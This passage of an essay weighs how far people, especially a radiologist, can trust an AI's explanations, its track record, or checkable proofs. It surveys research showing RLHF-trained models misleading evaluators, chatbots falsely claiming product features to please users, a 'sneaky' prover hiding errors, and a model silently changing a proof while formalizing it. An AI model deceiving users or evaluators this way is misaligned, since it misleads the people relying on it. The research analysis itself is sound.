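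Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based only on correctness, which meant choosing the right answer on the reading task and passing all the tests on the programming task. Evaluators then judged 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the approval-based rewards. On the reading task, evaluators often chose "not sure" because training had not rewarded better explanations and the model's explanations weren't convincing. This comparison bears most directly on filtered evidence because it changes what the training selects for and keeps the tasks the same.

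### What the critics found

Chandna and colleagues set out to build on this work. They noticed that their trained reading models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, and traced the problem to the code, which cut each story so short that the remaining text was not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without the story.

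So the reading model usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it. Training could only reward arguments that sounded right, as in the best-of-n model, where the selector chooses arguments that satisfy the reader and has no information about the patient.

Training a newer model (Llama 3.1) with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when the model had the full stories and reasoned step by step. When the newer model was given the shortened stories instead, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The original result seems to have depended on more than the missing text.

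Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the general-reward reading experiment and didn't repeat the human study. They also found that about 30% of the problems in the programming task were truncated, but in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect in that task.

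In that version, Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in widely used training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real people with limited time can't check a long document for every answer. The reply is a poor defence of the claim that standard training misleads people, since a competent developer would give the model the text it needs to answer. It is more convincing for explanations that raters approve without checking, for example if a company asked doctors to rate written diagnoses without showing them the scans.

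### Later experiments

Newer work measures what happens when readers act on an answer, rather than whether they approve of it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small Llama models as chatbots to advise shoppers, who could see the prices of three products but had to ask about their features. A larger model simulated the shoppers and rated the advice. The researchers scored each outcome at −1 if the shopper bought a product without the feature they needed, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1, depending on price, if the product had the feature. When the ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the outcome score fell below zero. The chatbots learned to claim features that the products didn't have.

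The alternative training, called hindsight simulation, simulated the purchase and told the rater how it had turned out before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and the true score then both rose. A study with human users also favoured this version. Ratings given after the outcome selected for good advice because the chatbot could no longer earn a high rating by raising false hopes.

In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) told a chatbot whether the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted. When the product had the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed it was present in 87.5% of cases before training on user satisfaction and 97.8% after. When the product lacked the feature, the model still claimed it was present in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after.

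After training, the likelihood ratio of a positive claim fell from 7.4 to 1.4. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the feature was present should have raised that to 76% on hearing the untrained assistant's claim, but only to 38% on hearing the trained one's. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed the feature was present 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9% before training. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs, and concluded that it had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

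These are the clearest figures on how training can make a claim uninformative, but they come from an artificial setting. The models were small, another model played the customers, and the researchers designed the shopping task so that an honest answer would often disappoint. The figures also concern single claims that the user couldn't check, whereas the radiologist can look at the edge of the nodule herself.

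In one well-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Chandna and colleagues accept that such cases have occurred in deployed systems, but attribute them to training on feedback from users rather than from the paid annotators used in standard RLHF.

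The 2026 paper also describes a finding by Sharma and colleagues that human raters tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs. Training on such ratings would push an AI towards agreeing with the radiologist. If the AI had been told that she reported the nodule as benign and still answered "malignant", its disagreement may be slightly stronger evidence, but the paragraph justifying it is no stronger as evidence than before.

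### Training on answers that can be checked

Defenders of AI explanations can reply that developers now also reward models for answers that have been checked and found correct, a reward that a model can't earn by arguing well for a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues' run that rewarded only correctness is consistent with this, as the model's explanations of wrong answers convinced far fewer evaluators.

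Training a model on checked answers improves its verdicts, so the radiologist should think the AI more likely to be right before she reads its reasons. This training also doesn't select reasons for how convincing they are, so the AI's explanation may be closer to a single draft than to the most convincing of 20. But it doesn't select for sound reasons unless the developer checks the reasons as well. The developer may well train the model on human approval afterwards, to make it pleasant to use, and the radiologist usually can't know how much of each kind of training it received.

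### Correcting for the filter

A reader who knows how someone selected the evidence can allow for the selection, as the listener in the coin example does when she knows which speaker she is dealing with. In the comments on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence* at LessWrong, Yudkowsky and his readers work out how a listener can do this with a hired arguer. She asks how good a case she would expect him to make if the evidence were evenly balanced. If his actual case is about that good, she should keep her current confidence in the conclusion. She should raise it if the case is better and lower it if the case is worse. Yudkowsky adds that her confidence should rise as the arguer makes his points and drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because she then knows he has no more points to make.

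The radiologist could do the same by raising her standards. Suppose she accepts only outstanding explanations, and a draft is outstanding 10% of the time if the nodule is malignant and 1% of the time if it is benign. With one draft, the ratio of these probabilities is 10. With five it is 8.4, and with 20 it is still 4.8. Selection does much less damage here because the AI needs many more attempts to find an outstanding case for a false conclusion. However, it is hard to find a standard that false explanations rarely meet. Fluency does not work. A better candidate is whether the explanation points her to something she had overlooked that turns out to be there.

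Yudkowsky also warns against using the filter as an excuse to dismiss an argument. *The Bottom Line* ends by noting that if the world's cleverest arguer says the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. The second essay adds that someone annoyed by an opposing argument probably already knows the subject and her own side's best points, so she can't assume that unseen evidence favours her. The radiologist is in roughly this position, since she made the case for "benign" herself. If the nodule measures 11 millimetres on last year's scan and 14 on this year's, it has grown, whatever the AI's reasons for mentioning it.

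Alexander grants that people who take arguments seriously, though more likely to fall for bad ones, are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. A radiologist who discounted every explanation completely would never learn from an AI that had detected something her field had missed.

But to correct for the filter, she has to know roughly how strong it is. If she thinks she is reading a single draft when it is the best of five, she will raise her estimate to 56% when she should raise it to 39%. If she thinks there is an even chance that it is a single draft or the best of 20, the ratio is about 1.35 and she should raise her estimate to 37%. Even a fair chance of heavy selection removes most of what she could have learned. To do better, she would need to know how often this system's explanations had satisfied radiologists when its answer was wrong, and she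 can't work that out from the explanation in front of her.

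## The case for relying on the track record instead

The radiologist could instead rely on how often the AI was right in past disagreements. If it was right in 80% of them, she has good reason to order the biopsy even if the explanation is clumsy, but if it was right in 3%, an excellent explanation shouldn't impress her much.

### Replacing your own reasons

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) summarizes the strongest version of this view. Someone is an epistemic authority for you if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. Under her pre-emption thesis, the authority's belief then replaces your other reasons on the question, which you still remember but stop counting.

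The authority need not be a person. Zagzebski allows that a GPS can be authoritative, so a driver who thinks the hotel is to the left but hears "turn right" should turn right. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, similarly argue that an AI can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert.

The main argument for pre-emption is the track-record argument, which Zagzebski adapts from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an AI and a radiologist each classify 1,000 nodules with known outcomes as malignant or benign. The AI classifies 900 correctly and the radiologist 820. They disagree about 160 nodules, and because there are only two possible answers, either the AI or the radiologist must be right each time. The AI is right in 120 of these cases and the radiologist in 40.

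If she always sides with the AI, she gets 900 right. If she keeps her own answer in a quarter of the disagreements, without knowing which ones she is right about, she can expect to get 880. On average, she loses half a correct answer each time she keeps her own. Whoever has the better record on a set of yes-or-no cases must be right in most of the disagreements.

The same arithmetic applies to her guess of 30%. If she and the AI disagreed about 100 nodules in 1,000 and the AI was right about 30 of them, she would have 40 more correct answers than the AI overall. So her guess implies that the AI is slightly less accurate than she is.

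Arnon Keren, another philosopher who accepts pre-emption, objects that the track-record argument leaves out a third option. A person who disagrees with an authority can suspend judgement, which avoids believing something false. Zagzebski replies that the authority can also call a question inconclusive, so you still do best by believing what the authority believes and suspending judgement when the authority does. She concedes that someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about gaining true ones could reasonably suspend judgement more often. In the clinic, a radiologist who suspends judgement still has to decide what to do, and waiting for another scan is risky if the nodule is malignant.

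Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, finds problems with pre-emption when a person and an authority agree. If the radiologist has good reasons of her own to think a nodule malignant and the AI agrees, pre-emption requires her to replace them all with the fact that the AI thinks so. She would lose her understanding of the case and gain nothing she could explain to the patient.

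Critics also ask what you should do if a doctor you have always trusted tells you to take 4,000 pills every hour. One answer is that you might be 99% sure that the doctor knows better than you about your medicines, but you are surer still that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. On this view, you should conclude that she is no authority on this question. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann likewise defends pre-emption against the objection that expert judgements can strike laypeople as outrageous.

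That answer works well for pills but is less helpful when an AI contradicts a whole field, because a discovery that overturns what experts believe can look as absurd to them as a malfunction.

### Validation over explanation in medicine

Several writers on medical AI reach a similar view without relying on the theory of authority. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) considers the demand that a system justify its recommendations by the principles of its field, and replies that doctors already make many decisions they can't explain this way. For example, they prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He thinks that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, verifying that a method is accurate can matter more than explaining how it works.

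Durán and Jongsma (2021) ask what would justify a doctor in believing a system whose workings she can't inspect. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes their answer as a set of reliability indicators that don't require anyone to look inside the algorithm, including the system's history of successes and failures.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot show whether an individual decision is right. A heat map over a chest X-ray, for example, shows which region influenced the system but not what the system detected there, and doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough validation instead, including tests on patients from hospitals that did not supply the training data.

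One problem with these explanations is how they are produced. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports Babic and colleagues' account in *Science* that explanation software finds a simpler function that closely approximates the opaque system's outputs, while the opaque system still makes the decision. These criticisms apply most directly to post-hoc rationales, and less well to the reasons in a language model's chain of thought, which may have shaped its answer.

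Others defend explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply to the charge that preferring an interpretable system to a more accurate one is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that patients benefit only if doctors use the system's outputs well, so preferring black boxes could itself do harm.

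Peters points out in *Living with Uncertainty* that human minds are opaque too. He imagines a neuroradiologist who supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by citing plaques on the scan, her training and the high accuracy of her past classifications. He thinks these are strong reasons, even though no one, including her, can be sure what caused her judgement. But he doesn't think reliability is enough, and also wants explanations that are understandable and sufficiently faithful.

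The radiologist's defence combines the AI's track record with a reason specific to this patient. The track record gives her the starting odds, and the explanation can then help her distinguish this nodule from others the AI also called malignant. The track record can completely replace the explanation only if the explanation's likelihood ratio is close to 1, meaning it would barely change those odds.

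### Move 37

In March 2016, professional Go players had to judge a surprising move by an AI that gave no reasons for it. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, was playing a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players conventionally thought it would give Lee too much territory. Some professional commentators thought the move was a mistake. David Silver, who led the project, later said that AlphaGo had estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

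AlphaGo won that game and the match, 4–1, and professionals came to admire the move. A commentator who had deferred to the program would have been right, and could have based that decision on its record alone, since it had beaten the European champion 5–0 and won the first game against Lee.

But two games later Lee played a surprising move of his own, and AlphaGo responded with several moves that commentators thought were bad. This time the commentators were right, and AlphaGo lost. It was the same system with a stronger record, and it still gave no reasons. So the record was a reason to trust AlphaGo's strange moves in general, but the commentators could not use it to identify which ones were errors.

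The result of a game is also indirect evidence about a single move, because a strong player can win despite a weak move. AlphaGo's win showed that it had outplayed Lee that day, but professionals had to study the move later to establish that it was good. A biopsy is much more direct evidence because it tests the disputed nodule itself.

Doubting a reliable machine can also cause harm. Pozzi and colleagues cite a 2015 accident at the Alton Towers theme park in England, when a person overruled a roller coaster's computerized safety system and five people suffered serious injuries.

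### When to withhold deference

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers whether pre-emption should extend to AI. Lange accepts that some systems may qualify as artificial epistemic authorities, but thinks three familiar objections to pre-emption become stronger when the authority is a machine.

An authority may not have considered everything known to the person who defers to it, and Lange worries that a system's statistical success will lead users to assume that it has. Deference can also trap people in a community with bad standards. He argues that this is harder to notice with an AI because it doesn't hesitate or express self-doubt as a person might. Someone who gives up her own reasons and gets only a verdict also ends up not understanding the case. This last objection is weaker against a language model that explains itself, provided the explanation is sound.

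Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view. The AI's output counts as a further reason, possibly a weighty one, alongside the user's own. He turns this into a rule on which the user defers to an established authority unless one of four conditions holds. For the radiologist, they might look like this:

- Domain mismatch. The developers validated the system on patients with healthy lungs, and this patient has had lung surgery.
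- Undermined reliability. She learns that the system has repeatedly responded to technicians' markers.
- Conflicting authority. A human expert or another AI that is about as reliable disagrees with it.
- Novel evidence. She knows that the patient had pneumonia six weeks before the scan, and it is plausible that the system didn't take this into account.

If none of these holds, she defers. The rule is therefore closer to pre-emption with exceptions than the name "total evidence" suggests. In practice, though, she has to keep using her own knowledge to check for exceptions. Lange counts this as an advantage, because experts who stop reasoning for themselves may lose the skill to notice when a system fails.

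Conflicting authority is the condition that matters most when an AI and the experts disagree. If the radiologist is about as reliable as the system, her own disagreement arguably meets the condition, and the rule never requires her to defer in a dispute. If the system is much more reliable than she and her colleagues, the condition is not met, and she should defer even if the whole field disagrees with the system, unless another exception applies. Whether she should defer therefore depends on how reliable each side is, which only a track record can show. Lange thinks that few current systems easily meet his requirements for an authority, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

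Explanations matter again for the novel-evidence condition, because to apply it she has to judge what the AI took into account. If an explanation discusses edge, growth and location but never mentions the pneumonia, that suggests the system missed it. It doesn't prove it, because an explanation can omit things that influenced the answer.

### A record of disagreements

The track-record argument assumes that the radiologist can't tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about. Suppose she can see one relevant difference among the 160 disagreements in the earlier example.

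| Patients | Disagreements | AI right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scarring | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| Scarring from an old infection | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 160 | 120 | 40 |

The AI is right in 75% of the disagreements overall but only 25% of those about scarred lungs. If she defers to it except when the patient has scarring, she gets 920 nodules right, more than either of them would alone. In the running example she attributed the nodule to an old infection, so the 25% figure may apply to her patient.

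Cases where an AI and a physician disagree are more likely to be unusual than cases where they agree, and the AI's average accuracy is least informative about unusual cases. The physician therefore needs to know how often the AI was right in past disagreements, preferably about similar patients. Some trials with physicians measure this, but a general accuracy figure doesn't show it.

An AI's track record also depends on how the developers decided which answers were correct. If they scored the system against radiologists' readings, every disagreement counted as an error, so a system that found cancers radiologists miss would look worse the more it found. Pozzi and colleagues quote Grote and Berens (2020), who think it reasonable for a dermatologist to defer to an algorithm partly because developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts. That may be a good reason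 for one doctor to defer, but it is a poor reason to side with the algorithm against those same experts.

Biopsies provide a better standard, but doctors don't choose patients for biopsy at random. If the radiologist overrules the AI, nobody takes a tissue sample. Suppose that, out of 100 disagreements like hers, radiologists order 30 biopsies and find 18 cancers, while another 12 cancers go undetected among the 70 patients they send home. Judged by the biopsies alone, the AI was right 60% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. A hospital could avoid this error by following up every disagreement, for instance with repeat scans over two years. For some questions, though, follow-up will never produce an outcome.

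Disagreements also accumulate slowly. If the AI was right in 7 of 10 settled disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 35% to 93%. If it was right in 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 79%. By the time 100 disagreements have been settled, the developer may have replaced the model, and it isn't clear how much of the old record applies to the new version.

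### Calling in a second expert

A radiologist who has no usable track record for the AI could ask a colleague. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" that requires a second opinion from another physician when an AI's diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge.

Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue in *Agree to disagree* that a physician who faces disagreement owes a justification for whichever view she adopts. Two physicians can work one out by exchanging reasons, but an opaque AI can't take part in such an exchange, so she needs to consult another human. The claim that no exchange is possible is weaker for a language model that answers follow-up questions, although its answers may not reflect how it reached its conclusion.

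How much the colleague helps depends on why the AI and the radiologist disagree. Suppose the colleague would side with the AI 80% of the time if the nodule is malignant and 15% of the time if it is benign. Support for the AI has a likelihood ratio of 5.3 and raises the radiologist's estimate from 30% to 70%. But if the AI has detected something that radiologists in general overlook, the colleague will probably overlook it too. If the figures are 40% and 30%, the same support raises her estimate only to 36%. So the rule works well when one doctor has made a mistake, and much less well when the AI disagrees with the whole profession.

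Jongsma and Sand object that the rule treats agreement as unproblematic. A doctor and an AI can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both be wrong. If disagreement calls for a second physician, they argue, so does agreement, and the AI would then save no time. Pozzi and colleagues add that when an AI agrees with a doctor's mistake, the doctor can become more confident in it.

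Pozzi and colleagues also argue that no single rule can work, because clinicians and AI systems disagree about different things. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers close monitoring without treatment. A second opinion could cause delay when treatment has to be prompt, and the second doctor might propose a third option.

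Dr Parker may have evidence that the system lacks, such as how stable the patient looks and how worried he is about bleeding. Dr Parker and the system may also have the same evidence but weigh his past bleeding differently. Or their recommendations may reflect different values, since one is cautious about the clot and the other about the drug. She might compromise on a short course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed. The radiologist has less room for compromise because the nodule is either malignant or benign, though she could order an early repeat scan instead of a biopsy.

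A track record is most useful when the dispute is about a fact someone can later check, such as whether there is a clot. Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment recommendations. If Dr Parker and the system agree about the clot and the chance of bleeding but differ on which risk is worth taking, she would do better to ask the patient than to look up how often the system has been right.

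## The case for treating an explanation as a list of claims to check

A radiologist who doesn't trust her own sense of whether an argument is good, and has no usable record of past disagreements with the AI, can still check a claim that a nodule has grown by measuring it. On this view, explanations are for making such checks possible, and an explanation is valuable to the extent that it makes checking a conclusion easier than reaching it.

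*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defends this view for people who make decisions with AI advice. In one example, an AI says there is a way through a maze and draws the path. A person can then check the answer by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall, instead of solving the maze themselves. How the AI found the path makes no difference to this check, so Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful to the AI's reasoning matters less than whether a person can use it to check the answer.

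Checkable answers can help even when they come from a system that is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who sorts images into 1,000 classes with 80% accuracy, and an AI that is right 10% of the time. If Avery can always tell when the AI is right, Avery can accept those answers, sort the other images alone, and reach 82% accuracy (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), a gain Avery would miss by ignoring the AI because of its track record.

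Fok and Weld support their view with 29 results from earlier studies in which people received an AI's answer with an explanation. In five of these results, the explanation let people verify the answer, and each time people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The explanation did not let people verify the answer in the other 24, and only three of those showed such a gain. In those three, showing people only the AI's answer and its confidence also produced a gain.

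Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were published, so the pattern may be less neat than it looks. They put two studies of multiple-choice questions about long texts in opposite categories, one with a written rationale and one with an interactive rationale. Someone who didn't know the results might have sorted a few of the 29 studies differently.

A failed check can show that the AI's reason is bad without showing that its answer is wrong. If the AI's path runs through a wall, the maze may still have another way out. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. They conjecture that a path to the recommended exit would not help much, while the shortest paths to all three would. The radiologist's question is similar, because she has to compare cancer with the harmless conditions that look like it.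 An explanation that lists only the signs of cancer leaves out the other side of that comparison, even if every sign it lists is present.

Still, once she has measured the growth herself, Mosmann and colleagues' full ratio of 3.40 applies, and her 30% becomes 59%. (The true figure is lower if the AI's verdict, which she has already counted, rested on the growth.)

### From proofs to impressions

Explanations vary a great deal in how much checking they allow.

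| What the AI supplies | What the reader has to do | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof | Run the checker and read the statement it checked | The statement may differ from the claim |
| Runnable code | Run it on cases with known answers | It may fail on a case nobody tried |
| A pointer to a passage, or to a place on a scan | Look there | The passage may exist without settling the question |
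| A chain of informal steps | Follow every step | One step among many may fail |
| An appeal to overall judgement | Decide whether to trust it | Anything |

Lean is a proof assistant, a program used to write machine-checked proofs. A user states a theorem in Lean's formal language and writes a proof, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from a small set of logical rules.

Code is easy to run, but readers who run it learn only about the cases they try, and the people in Wen and colleagues' pilot study tried very few.

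A pointer to evidence can be nearly conclusive or nearly useless, depending on the question. In Fok and Weld's example, a highlighted sentence in a trusted source settles that Einstein was born in Ulm. An AI can also explain why it classified a film review as positive by highlighting the reviewer's delight at the special effects, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. Citations that seem to support wrong answers can mislead specialists too.

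Informal steps take much more work to check. When OpenAI published its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. If an AI says only that a nodule's overall appearance is worrying, the radiologist has no specific claim to check and can only ask how often such impressions have been right.

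The AI can often make a reason easier to check without changing its content. To check "The nodule has grown," she has to search through two scans. If the AI also names the slices and marks the two points it measured between, she can check the claim in seconds.

### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has the most checkable explanations of any field, and a release by OpenAI in October 2026 shows how much that helps experts. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, with most of the work done by an unreleased model. Many contained claimed solutions to questions that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant.

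About 42% of the main results in the manuscripts OpenAI released came with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. For an earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it had helped to formalize the proofs and had taken responsibility for their correctness.

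Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 of the most prominent groups. Xie recorded a Lean proof of the headline result in 19 of them, including the claim that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. Five more had Lean proofs only of side results. The remaining 14 had no Lean proofs. They include a case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and a proof that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. That last proof relies on another OpenAI manuscript that has no Lean proof. Xie used an AI model to read the files and ran none of the Lean code, so these counts show which proofs OpenAI supplied, not whether Lean accepts them.

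According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated the argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others had borrowed from it. OpenAI withdrew all three a day after their release. It also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

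Some mathematicians were delighted, and Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried most about the proofs that Lean had not checked, and he wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Readers could then better judge the unchecked proofs, because the model's success rate gives some indication of how easily it produces convincing but wrong ones.

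Others had trouble even reading the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. Melissa Lee of Monash University recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin.

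The Hodge result, for example, has no Lean proof. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reported that the proof had still not passed verification. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that it had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood it. In principle any specialist could follow the proof's steps, but it sits near the bottom of the scale because following them takes so much work.

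### What Lean does and doesn't check

For the results that do have Lean proofs, somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) explains that Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement.

People often get this comparison wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean and reviewed the translations by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 translations. In seven other cases, they found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by 2 October 2026.

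Formal proof at least leaves people much less to read. *LeanReviewBench* cites a project on Brownian motion whose main theorem depends on 227 pieces of Lean code. A tool narrowed these to the 14 that a person needs to compare with the mathematics, and Lean checks the rest. As Lean code gets easier to produce, this comparison becomes the bottleneck, according to *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026).

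Even when the formal statement is correct, a Lean proof of it doesn't show that the written argument is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the school exercise of proving that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof that factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), then asked GPT-6 Astra to turn it into a Lean proof. The model used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who heard that the argument had "passed Lean" would have been misled about the argument, though not about the theorem.

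They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's best-known result, a proof announced in September 2026 that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper controls a function using four extra derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean formalization uses a different calculation that needs five, so it proves a weaker result.

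Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians can believe the theorem because Lean has checked a proof of it, while the paper meant to explain it remains unchecked. The paper is then rather like a post-hoc rationale for an answer.

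A dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is about which statement was proved. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, and described this as part of a million-dollar prize problem. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code, released later, establishes only "weak existence", which the official problem description does not accept without further properties. This is one critic's reading, and the physicists who released the code published their own assessment. But if Woit is right, someone who only ran the code would not discover the mismatch.

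### Checking ten steps out of forty

Most explanations have no Lean proof, and experts rarely have time to check everything. Suppose an argument has 40 steps, each depending on the last, and a reader checks ten of them at random. If exactly one step is wrong, she has a 25% chance of finding it.

A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the argument is sound. She would always get one if the argument were sound, and 75% of the time if one step were wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.75, or 1.33. With n steps checked, the ratio is 40/(40 − n). The table assumes she started out thinking the argument was equally likely to be sound or to have one wrong step.

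| Steps checked | Chance of finding the flaw | Ratio if she finds nothing | Chance that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1.33 | 57% |
| 20 | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 30 | 75% | 4 | 80% |
| 36 | 90% | 10 | 91% |

These figures overstate how much the check helps, because they assume that she recognizes the flaw whenever she looks at it. Errors tend to survive in the steps that are hardest to check, such as a page of estimates or a line beginning "it is easy to see". If she would notice the flaw in such a step only 40% of the time, ten random checks would find it 10% of the time, and a clean result would raise her estimate from 50% to just 53%. If she skips the hard steps because she is busy, she won't find the flaw at all.

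A partial check works better against careless work. If four of the 40 steps are wrong, checking ten at random will find at least one error 70% of the time.

An explanation also withstands errors better when its reasons are independent. One wrong step breaks a chain of reasoning, but the radiologist could reject the upper-lobe reason and lose almost nothing. Because her reasons differ in weight and in how easily she can test them, she should check the growth first instead of picking a reason at random.

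More checkers don't necessarily help, because AI reviewers may well miss the same errors, much as drafts from a single system resemble one another. If each review had a one-in-four chance of finding a flaw, twelve independent reviews would all miss it only 3% of the time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a number theory draft that passed twelve rounds of checks by Claude and GPT models. A separate checking tool, OSVerify, then found an error that affected the draft in three places. One case can't show how often this happens.

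An error in an argument is weaker evidence against its conclusion than one might expect. OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions all survived revision. A model that is good at mathematics can be right about a theorem and still make mistakes in the proof, so an expert who finds a bad step should reject the argument but lose much less confidence in the answer.

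### Training models to be checkable

Developers can train a model to write explanations that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it accepted. They repeated the process, so each new verifier learned from the sneaky prover's solutions in the previous round.

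During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues then gave solutions to people who had limited time to check them. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, although the training had optimized the solutions for a small model to understand, not for people.

Readers judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately. The same training taught one model to write clearly and the other to hide its errors, and a reader who sees a single clear solution doesn't know which kind of model wrote it. The benefit depends on the developer rewarding only correct solutions, which requires an answer key during training.

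Kirchner and colleagues were trying to fix the loss of legibility caused by training a model only to get answers right. So training on checked answers may make an AI's reasons harder to follow, as Bauerschmidt and Lee's colleague found with the October manuscripts.

Later AI systems for mathematics have increasingly checked their proofs with Lean. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* describes models that act as agents and revise their code until Lean accepts it. Lean is a much stricter verifier than a small language model, but it accepts a correct proof however unclear it is. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) analysed a random sample of 96 of OpenAI's 524 Lean projects and found that 40% of the proofs would be shorter without their own intermediate claims, compared with 13% in mathlib, Lean's main library, which people wrote. A mathematician who turned to the code because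 she couldn't follow the paper would probably not get much further.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Sometimes an expert can't check a reason because it uses a concept her field doesn't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, found a way to test such reasons using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from the program that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge and chose positions to illustrate each one. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

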